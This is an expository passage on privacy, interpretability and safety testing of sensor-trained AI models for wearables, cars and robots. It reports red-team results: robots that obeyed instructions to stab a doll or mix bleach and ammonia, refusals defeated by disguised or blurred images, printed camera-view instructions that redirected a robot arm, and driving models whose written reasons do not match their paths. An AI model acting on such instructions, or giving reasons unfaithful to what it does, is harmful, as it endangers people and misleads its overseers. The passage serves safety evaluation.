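Developers have several ways to protect people, and each deals with a different threat.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Raw recordings, which stay with the user | Any embedding or prediction that the device sends | Battery, memory and smaller models |
| Federated learning | Raw recordings used in training | Information in the model updates | Communication and slower training |
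| Differential privacy | Each person's contribution to the trained model | People whose data the model analyses later | Accuracy, especially for rare conditions |
| Restricted access | Data from people without permission | Misuse by approved users, and leaks | Delay and fewer independent checks |

Processing data on the device is the simplest of these protections to understand, but how much privacy it provides depends on what the device sends out. A watch that sends only a step count reveals little, but embeddings like BCG-FM's, sent from a bed, can be used to identify the sleeper.

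In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from these changes, so developers often add encryption that reveals only their sum across many devices. Federated learning suits masked reconstruction, which needs one person's recording at a time. It works much less well for BCG-FM's contrastive training, which compares each sleeper with thousands of others, because a single bed has data from only one or two people.

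Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result of training. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ only in that person's data, a training method $A$ must satisfy

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $S$. A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including someone's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, ignoring $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is nearly 3,000 times. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise.

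A differential privacy guarantee protects a person less if it covers each recording separately rather than all of that person's data. SensorFM's developers sampled up to 70 days per wearer. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each day sounds strong, but it can weaken to $\varepsilon = 7$ for all 70 days together. The added noise usually harms accuracy less in larger datasets, so companies with millions of users can provide this protection with less loss of accuracy than a hospital can.

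Even perfect differential privacy in training would not stop an employer from running the finished model on a worker's watch data and inferring depression. Preventing that requires limits on who may use the model and for what.

### People who never agreed to be recorded

The owner of a watch can at least read its privacy policy, but a pedestrian can't refuse to appear in a passing car's recordings. Household robots record visitors, children and carers, who may not know that the robot has a camera.

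People can misuse such recordings without any advanced model. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' car cameras with one another. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that pictures taken by test versions of a robot vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media through workers hired to label them. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the testers had agreed to share data, but one person's agreement doesn't cover everyone else in the home.

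Blurring faces helps protect privacy, but it leaves a person's clothing, gait and location visible. It can also remove information that a car needs, such as whether a pedestrian is looking towards it. Lidar does not record the facial detail that a photograph shows, but it does record body shape and movement.

Differential privacy is harder to apply to bystanders than to customers. To limit one pedestrian's influence on a model, a developer must know which recordings she appears in. Finding those recordings could require identifying her, which the developer is trying to prevent.

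### The law on inferred health data

European Union law protects inferred information fairly broadly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), health data include any personal data that reveal someone's state of health, and companies generally need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules for sensitive data also cover information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In 2024, the court applied the rules for health data to online orders for pharmacy medicines, even when the customer will probably, but not certainly, take the medicine.

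In 2015, European data-protection authorities advised that raw sensor data count as health data if someone can use them to draw conclusions about a person's health, even inaccurate ones. On that reading, a wrong prediction of diabetes from watch data is still health data, and so are many of the recordings described in this section.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that what counts as anonymous can depend on whether the organisation holding the data has realistic means of identifying the person. A gait recording that was effectively anonymous when a company received it could therefore become personal data as matching methods improve.

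The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data. The ban doesn't cover physical states such as fatigue, so an employer's wristband may be allowed to estimate fatigue but not sadness.

The GDPR protects bystanders, but it exempts purely personal or household activity, which can cover a family's use of a robot at home. The exemption doesn't cover a manufacturer that collects the recordings for training. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that it also doesn't cover a homeowner's fixed camera that films the street.

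In the United States, protection depends more on who holds the data. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that work for them. It usually doesn't apply to a company that sells watches directly to consumers, even if the watch produces the same diagnosis as a clinic.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, explicitly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, and it lets consumers sue. California's privacy law treats inferences used to build a consumer's profile as personal information. It also counts gait patterns as biometric information, along with sleep, health and exercise data that contain identifying information. Illinois's biometric privacy law lists fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face as identifiers, but not gait.

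## Finding out what a model has represented internally

Linear probes can detect smoking or depression from a watch wearer's data, and developers can also use them to check what a model represents before it controls a machine. Developers need such tools because a model that turns sensor readings into movements produces little they can read. A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and although this text may be incomplete or misleading, it sometimes reveals a mistake in time for someone to stop it. When a robot's hand stops halfway to a cup, the developer has only the camera pictures, the motor commands and thousands of unlabelled numbers from inside the network to work out why.

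### Probes and interventions

A successful probe shows that an embedding contains some piece of information, but not that the model uses it. A driving network's embeddings might contain the colour of the car ahead, and a probe would find it even if the network brakes the same way for red and blue cars. Researchers also need to train a probe on the raw input as a baseline, because it may predict where a car will be in one second as well as a probe on the embeddings does.

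Researchers test whether a model uses the information by altering the embedding and observing the output. Suppose a network represents a neighbouring car by two numbers, (0.2, 0.5), and a probe for "this car will enter our lane" has the weights (0.6, −0.1). The probe's score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07. Adding twice the weights to the embedding gives (1.4, 0.3), which raises the score to 0.81. If running the rest of the network on the altered numbers produces a planned path that slows or swerves, the network probably uses that information. But a large enough change in any direction can make a network malfunction, so a change of the same size in a random direction is a useful control.

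In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed robots' behaviour by altering the internal representations of OpenVLA in simulation and of π0 on a real arm, without retraining either model. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites work in which such changes affected a robot's speed and height. Its own method targets features that the researchers choose in advance, so they can compare the results with known true values. This comparison is easier for a robot's height than for most things a language model represents, because the robot's instruments measure height.

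### Separating mixed features

Sparse autoencoders can reveal features that nobody listed beforehand, while probes detect only what someone thought to look for. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why the individual numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret. A robot policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper's movement, is spread over several numbers.

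A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an embedding $x$ as a sum of fixed directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

There are more directions than numbers in $x$, but almost all the amounts $f_i$ are zero for any one embedding. A common training loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second makes it costly to use many features at once.

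The features are unlabeled, so researchers usually name each one by looking at the recordings that activate it most strongly. This works fairly well for video but would work much less well for wristband signals, which few people can interpret. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) mentions another problem, which is that some features in models that combine pictures and words respond to only one of the two. A cup in a picture and the word "cup" might then have separate features.

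An accurate reconstruction can still lose information the model needs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five robot models in which Grant and colleagues found that averaging the internal numbers over all input positions destroyed information needed for actions, although the reconstructions were good. A feature with a convincing name still needs to be tested by intervening on the model. One group that trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 did this by adding and removing individual features.

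### Turning predictions into pictures

Developers of world models can train a decoder to convert a predicted embedding into an image. A person looking at the image can then notice that a cup has vanished without having decided in advance to look for cups. But the decoder has learned from many images what scenes usually contain, so it may add lane markings that the embedding doesn't represent, or omit a pedestrian that it does.

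A decoded picture explains more about a system's behavior when the system uses its predictions to choose actions. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner compares predicted embeddings to choose a movement, so a wrong prediction directly affects what the robot does. DriveVLA-W0 skips picture generation while driving, so a picture generated afterwards might show what the network had learned about the street, but it would be weak evidence of why the car took a particular path.

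### What driving models represent about other cars

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) is the most detailed study of prediction and planning inside driving models. It examines three models. One learned by copying recorded drivers (behaviour cloning), one learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), and the third, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three receive lists of tracked vehicles and map features, not camera images or lidar scans, and the first two have only 1.4 and 1.2 million parameters. The study therefore tests methods that could also work on sensor foundation models, but it does not provide direct evidence about them.

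The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes to predict which square a vehicle would be in one to four seconds later. They needed no human labels because the recordings show where each vehicle went. They trained some probes on the models' embeddings and others on the raw input. The table shows how many points the embeddings added to the F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for predictions of other vehicles' positions.

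| Model | Training scenes | Collision rate with vehicles | Gain, 1 second ahead | Gain, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | 18.3% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 10,000 | 7.3% | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 9.1% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 6.0% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 2.3% | 5.6 | −0.8 |

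For the model that copied drivers, prediction and driving improved together and levelled off at about 10,000 scenes. Even then, the F1 score for other vehicles stayed below 10. The same kind of probe scored above 50 for the car's own future position, so the model represented its own plan much more clearly than other vehicles' movements.

The reinforcement-learning model doesn't fit this pattern. Its collision rate fell by three quarters while its advantage in predicting other cars four seconds ahead disappeared. A developer therefore can't assume that a linear probe will find better predictions in a safer policy. A policy that can change its action every tenth of a second may have little use for a long forecast.

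Jeon and colleagues then looked at simulated crashes. In the behaviour-cloning model, the probe's signal for the area near the car became clearly stronger only in the last second before impact. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that second, so by then it is too late to stop. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern in far fewer crashes. But a model that represents a dangerous car early may avoid the crash, which keeps that episode out of the sample. The result therefore helps explain these crashes but doesn't show how often the models are late in general.

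Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles from the simulation. The models then left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier, but this effect was smaller after training on more data. They conclude that the models relied partly, and spuriously, on the presence of other cars. Empty roads are also rare in the training data, so this may be another example of distribution shift.

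To find out whether predictions affect plans, the researchers altered the numbers that represented a neighbouring car in an early layer, then used a probe on a later layer to read the model's plan for its own car. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for behaviour cloning, 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for SMART. In some of these cases, the researchers corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan would improve. It did in 8 of 16, 5 of 5 and 7 of 13 cases, respectively.

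These results are good evidence that information about other cars influences the plan, and stronger evidence than a probe alone could provide. They are weaker evidence that correcting predictions would prevent crashes, because the researchers measured the plan with a probe and did not test whether the car drove more safely after the alteration. The researchers show examples in which a random alteration left the plan unchanged or made it worse, but a success rate for random alterations would have been a stronger control.

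### Models that give reasons

Another approach is to train the model to write down its reasons. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short "chain of causation", such as slowing down because of a speed bump, and then plans a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video segments with such explanations. In a further training stage, software converted each planned path into simple manoeuvres and gave a reward of 1 if they matched the stated decision in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.

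NVIDIA expects reasons to make driving safer, to let people and software check decisions, and to provide more to learn from. There is some evidence for the first of these. On difficult scenes, a small version trained with reasons had an average path error of 0.868 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained on paths alone. (Both figures use the best of six predicted paths.)

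However, a model can drive better without giving true reasons for its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at it. Learning to write explanations could improve a network's representation of the street, much as predicting images does for DriveVLA-W0, even if the path never depends on the explanation. An annotator compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasons had stayed the same or got worse.

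Alpamayo's design makes this possible. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that produces the path can use the network's internal results for the camera images and the car's recent movements, as well as the written reason. That part could therefore plan a stop from the image of a pedestrian, regardless of what is written about her.

### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

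Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same, edited the model's written reason and let the model plan a path from the edited text. One kind of edit changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images.

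The table gives the average shift in metres. The ORION results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA needed some text to be present, but its meaning mattered less, whereas in Alpamayo-1.5 the meaning mattered more than the presence. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason had no more effect than paraphrasing it, while a false reason moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and by about 2.1 metres at the end. The most likely explanation is that the images already supply the information needed to plan the path, but a false sentence can still interfere.

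Two metres is a small change for a reversed decision. At 10 metres a second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds if it keeps going and 32 metres if it brakes evenly to a stop. Not every edit was that drastic, but a path that followed the text would surely have moved further. When the text is wrong about the road being clear, passengers are better off in a car that responds to the camera image of a pedestrian, but a path that is this independent of the text also makes the text a poor explanation of what the car does.

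Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may explain part of this gap, because Alpamayo's reasons often concern small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up to the right of where it was pointing. The researchers also found individual cases in which the reason and the path clearly disagreed.

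In a third test, they digitally removed the object given as the reason in a model's explanation. The new explanations no longer mentioned it, so the text depends on the scene. But the new path did not always match the new explanation.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at planning paths for the changed scenes, but only ten of the 13 were driving models, too few to rule out a modest link between answering and planning.

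Developers can train a model so that its stated reasoning and its path agree more closely. Foutter and colleagues built a critic that scores whether the scene, each step of the reasoning and the path fit together, and used its scores as a reward. They report that this made reasoning 4% more faithful than the leading existing method did, and that the model responded 1.6 times as much to changes in rare, artificially generated scenes. But they point out that a model can pass every consistency check while calculating its path in a way its stated reasoning doesn't describe. This kind of training could remove mismatches between reasoning and movement, which are a useful warning sign, without fixing what causes them.

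### The cost in time

A model writes its explanation one word or part of a word at a time, so longer explanations take longer. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 had a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. This delay is short enough for many purposes, but achieving it depends on the hardware and on keeping the explanation short.

The delay grows if the model writes a separate reason for each of several possible paths. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one reason for all the paths and made the path generator more efficient. Together, the changes cut the delay by up to 69%, with little loss of accuracy or variety. The small loss of variety suggests that different reasons don't lead to very different paths, because sharing one reason should then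 have made the paths much more alike.

### Are sensor-trained models harder to oversee?

One reason to think sensor models are harder to interpret than language models is that they lack text to read. Someone reading a language model's reasoning can notice a problem nobody had thought of, whereas a probe tests only for something a researcher chose in advance. Manalu and colleagues' results show that adding written reasons to a driving model hasn't solved this. Häon and colleagues add that methods for interpreting robot models fall far short of what engineers have in classical robotics, where explicit equations describe how an arm moves.

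But many sensor-trained models have narrow jobs and deal with things that instruments can measure. A driving model outputs a path, and separate software can check whether that path crosses a kerb, whatever the model's reasons for producing it. Jeon, Kim and colleagues could score thousands of internal predictions automatically because the recordings showed where each car went. No instrument can record whether a language model intends to deceive someone. The text that language models write isn't fully reliable either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models often didn't mention hints that had influenced their answers.

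The second argument is convincing for a model that estimates heart rate or predicts the positions of cars. It is weaker for a model with a broader job, such as running a household robot that accepts any spoken request. It also covers only the physical part of a decision. In Waymo's school-bus incidents, instruments could record where the bus was and whether its lights were flashing, but not why the car drove on.

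## Testing and limiting machines before and during use

Even when developers can't tell why a machine acted as it did, they can test it before use and restrict its movements during use. They need to do both, because a speed limit may stop a robot arm from hitting someone but won't stop a robot from slowly pouring bleach into a drink.

### Asking a robot to do something dangerous

Robot safety research used to focus mostly on avoiding collisions. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University argued in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that robots now also need "semantic safety", because the models that control them interpret scenes and spoken requests. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are. For example, putting a can of soup on a hotplate is fine, but putting a can of compressed air there is dangerous. The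 researchers introduced a set of test questions called ASIMOV.

*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents a second version of the benchmark, based on accounts of real injuries and on robots' operating limits. In one part, the model gets a description of a situation and must judge how badly someone could get hurt. In another, it gets a rule, for example that each of its arms can lift 10 kilograms, and must point to the objects it may pick up. In a third, it gets a video and must identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury.

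ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which DeepMind released in November 2026, tests whether people can trick a robot into accepting an unsafe request by disguising it. Press reports of the results conflict. According to Infobae, Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News reports 98.8% and 73.5%, and says the test used 1,500 prompts. If both outlets' percentages cover all 1,500 prompts, Argon accepted about 8 unsafe requests according to Infobae's figure, or 18 according to UA.News's. Both reports show a large improvement, but nobody outside the company has verified it.

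A model that gives safe answers may still act unsafely. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always safe. In the simulation, the models often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the gap between the two tests is a good reason not to approve a robot based on written answers.

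### The Robocurve tests

The American company Robocurve tested three models on real robot arms in its RoboHarm test, published in September 2026. Each model received five dangerous instructions 20 times. The instructions were to stab a baby doll, heat a can of compressed air, push a screwdriver into a toaster, put a power bank in water, and pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Every scene also contained a harmless object that the robot could have used instead, according to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*. Human raters sorted the trials into five categories, from a refusal on safety grounds to a completed harmful act.

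The table shows results per 100 trials from Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

| Model | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

All of Fable's refusals came from the doll task. It was the only task whose instruction named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test can't show which of the two made Fable refuse. Many attempts failed because the robots were clumsy, and 25 of the 300 trials ended when an arm overheated. The protection these failures provide will disappear as robots improve.

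Fable and Astra are general models that can also answer in words. MolmoAct2 is a vision-language-action model and cannot refuse. A policy that outputs only movements needs another component to refuse for it. Robocurve attributes MolmoAct2's failures to lack of skill rather than caution. In an earlier Robocurve test, it had completed none of 100 harmless tasks.

In November, Robocurve published RoboSpoof, which examined how much refusals depend on the camera. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes the design. Two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google each controlled a pair of robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. Robocurve gave each model five dangerous tasks under three conditions and ran each combination 12 times, for 900 trials in all. The models received the original pictures in the first condition and pictures blurred as if the lens were unclear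 in the second. In the third, Robocurve used AI to disguise the danger, for example by replacing a doll with an apple and a toaster with a pot.

Some press reports, including Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, describe robots exceeding an accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the pictures were blurred. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) instead reports how often a model attempted the dangerous act, which was in 81 of 300 trials with the original pictures, 263 with blurred ones and 291 with disguised ones.

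These three numbers reflect different failures. The models had enough evidence in the original pictures to refuse, so the 27% is a failure of judgement. The disguised pictures made the request look harmless, and a sensible person watching the same screen would probably also have cut the apple, so the 97% mainly shows that reliable refusals depend on accurate pictures. The blurred pictures are the most worrying, because a dirty lens is common and needs no attacker. A careful person who couldn't tell what was on the table would stop and check before using a knife.

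RoboHarm's two general models attempted 158 of 160 trials (99%) outside the doll task, compared with 27% in RoboSpoof. The tests used different tasks and sets of models. Arab48 also suggests that the RoboSpoof models had instructions not to do harmful tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

Words in front of the camera can also change what a robot does. In a study described by Arab48, researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design placed printed instructions in view of a robot arm's camera in 5,670 trials with three models. Some sheets that claimed to come from someone in authority, or that directly contradicted the operator, often succeeded in changing the robot's behavior.

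### What twenty refusals can prove

Fable refused to stab the doll in all 20 trials. To find out how much this proves, let $p$ be the chance that the model attempts the act in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ refusals in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

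$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 trials it gives an upper bound of 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. So despite Fable's perfect record, its true rate of attempts could be as high as one trial in seven. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out that Robocurve used a single wording for each task, so the bound also applies only to this doll, table and sentence.

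A perfect score on 1,500 prompts would lower the bound to 0.2%, which is still high for a machine that acts all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. At an error rate of 0.2%, it would make 20. To show that such a robot makes fewer than one dangerous movement a year, a developer would need about 11 million movements without one, which would take one robot three years. A thousand robots could do this in just over a day, but if they all worked in the same warehouse, with the same floor, lighting and staff, the result would be little evidence that they were safe in a hospital.

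Measured success rates are uncertain too. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials. Its true success rate could plausibly be from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, the range narrows to 88.0–91.8%. NVIDIA notes that most published benchmarks use too few trials to establish which of two policies is better.

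### 275 million miles

Deaths on the road are so rare that the same calculation gives enormous distances. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked them out in 2016 using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars cause no deaths at all, the number of miles needed to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher is

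$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. After one death, the distance needed to pass rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

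Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the first figure, but its cars drove them with many versions of the software. A strict proof would require restarting the count after every update that could change how the car drives. In practice, nobody discards the old miles, which is reasonable if an update is small. But it is hard to know whether an update to a learned controller is small, because retraining a network to handle school buses can also change how it handles cyclists.

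Injuries are a more practical measure than deaths. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, fewer than a million miles without one would be enough evidence of a lower rate. Using injuries as evidence about deaths assumes that when injuries fall, deaths fall too. That is plausible, but driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, so they might reduce minor injuries more than deaths, or the reverse.

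### Simulation as evidence

A simulator can repeat a rare situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. The overall rate of harm is

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

where $f_i$ is how often situation $i$ occurs per mile and $p_i$ is the chance that it ends in harm. Suppose that a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. A car would have to drive a billion miles to encounter this 10,000 times, but a simulator can produce 10,000 cases in an afternoon on enough computers. If the car hits the child in two of them, this situation contributes $10^{-5} \times 0.0002$, or 0.2 collisions per 100 million miles.

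Developers can save more time by focusing on cases where the outcome is uncertain. If a car always stops in time for a child 50 metres away and never does for one 5 metres away, tests at distances in between are more informative. A coarse first round of tests can find the uncertain range, and developers can use most of the remaining runs there.

The simulator supplies only $p_i$, so the frequencies have to come from real roads. Any situation missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. The estimate of $p_i$ also depends on how closely the simulated pictures, brakes and people resemble real ones. NVIDIA points out that when developers train and test a model in the same simulator, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the setup. LingBot-VLA, for instance, did far better in simulation than on real robots, though the tasks differed.

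A simulator that is itself a learned model, such as a video generator trained on driving recordings, can miss a driving policy's failures if both models' training data have the same gaps. Suppose the recordings contain very few children running into the road. The policy may then respond badly to them, and the generator may show children running unrealistically, perhaps always stopping at the kerb. The policy can then pass the test without facing the situation it handles badly. Engineers usually have too few real recordings of such events to notice the mistake.

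The problem is smaller if the simulator learned from different data, or if its errors matter little to the result. Inaccurate leaves, for example, may not affect a braking test. Developers can also compare the simulator's predictions with real trials of common failures, such as a missed grasp. A good match is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of events that nobody has recorded.

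DeepMind's latest robot system has some of this circularity. According to Infobae, Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulations from a real scene during development, helped to investigate why tasks failed, and now supervises the robot's decisions. If Argon models the behavior of hot oil incorrectly, the same error could affect the simulations, the investigation of failures and the supervision. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Running the final tests in an independent simulator would make such an error easier to detect.

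### Limits on speed and distance

Since testing can't rule out rare failures, engineers also limit what a machine may do while it runs. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

A safety layer usually runs on a separate processor, a small computer with short, simple programs. Many of these processors do every calculation twice, on two circuits, and stop the machine if the answers differ. They keep working even if the large network crashes or outputs a command for a wild movement.

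One common layer is a safety filter, a program that sits between the policy and the motors. It passes on any command that satisfies a rule and replaces any other command with the closest one that does. Suppose the rule limits the robot's speed towards a person according to the distance $d$ between them:

$$v_{\max} = (d - 0.5\text{ m}) \times 1\text{ per second}$$

A robot 1.5 metres from a person may approach at up to 1 metre a second. If the policy commands 2 metres a second, the filter reduces the speed to 1, but it leaves a command of 0.6 unchanged. The limit falls to 0.5 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre, and to zero at half a metre. If the person stands still and the measurements are perfect, the robot can never come closer than half a metre. Engineers can prove this from the equation alone, whatever the policy outputs. They call this kind of rule a control barrier function.

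In practice, people move and measurements arrive late. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot approaches at 1 metre a second, and the distance reading is 0.2 seconds old. The gap has shrunk by 0.52 metres since the measurement, so when the filter uses a reading of 1.5 metres, the true distance is 0.98 metres and the robot is moving at about twice the speed the rule allows. Engineers can add a margin for the delay. A person could still walk into a stationary robot, but engineers can make the robot back away if there is room behind it.

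A missed person is a much bigger problem. If the camera network fails to detect someone 1.5 metres away and the nearest object it lists is a wall at 5 metres, the filter calculates a limit of 4.5 metres a second. That calculation is correct for the wall, but the robot may hit the person at full speed. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, makes the more general point that a missed pedestrian or a false obstacle changes the set of actions that the machine treats as possible. In columns for The Robot Report, a trade publication, one writer argues that formal guarantees should replace long lists of test cases. This is achievable for the filter's equation but not for the perception network, because nobody has an equation for what a person looks like.

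Sensors that don't need to recognise anything are a partial solution. A safety-rated laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is there, so a person in an unusual costume counts as an obstacle just like a pallet. This works well when a robot should keep away from everything. But a household robot has to touch cups, doors and sometimes people, so the filter needs exceptions, and telling a cup from a hand still requires recognition.

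Force limits don't need a camera, but they take effect only after contact. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force and pressure a robot working beside people may apply to different parts of the body. The Robot Report compares a robot that detects 1 newton of force with one that detects 50 and argues that high sensitivity can sometimes compromise safety. One plausible reason is that users may be tempted to weaken or bypass the limit if the robot stops at every light touch. Force limits also assume that the robot's own surfaces touch the person, so a gentle push could still cause injury if the gripper holds a knife.

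### Safety outside and inside the model

For factories and warehouses, NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* recommends combining "inside-out" protection on the robot with "outside-in" systems that monitor the whole workspace. A ceiling camera can detect a worker approaching behind a shelf, where the robot's own sensors can't. But the camera helps only where it is installed, and if both systems rely on similar networks, they may miss the same person.

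DeepMind builds some of the protection into the model. Its robots can detect people entering their working area and are designed to stop, but *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Gemini Robotics 2.5 also checks its reasoning while the robot moves. Infobae reports that, in DeepMind's own evaluations, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. A 43% rise is possible only if the robot had previously failed to finish safely in at least 30% of tasks near people, though some of those failures may have been unfinished tasks rather than unsafe ones.

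A learned check of this kind can account for things that a distance rule ignores, such as a pan of hot oil or a baby on the floor. But it can also be wrong in the same situations as the policy it supervises. It is best used in addition to the simple limits, so that its mistakes can make the robot slower or more cautious but can never raise its maximum speed.

Monitoring has to cover a robot's behaviour as well as its equipment. The Robot Report describes FreezeVLA, an attack in which a single image made a robot stop responding to instructions. The camera, model and controller may all still be working during such an attack, so a monitor that checks only whether each part is running would raise no alarm. A better monitor would detect that the robot had received an instruction but hadn't moved.

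### What robot standards require

Industrial robots have long had detailed safety standards. The main one, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, reduce them, and give safety functions such as emergency stops a specified level of reliability, typically fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

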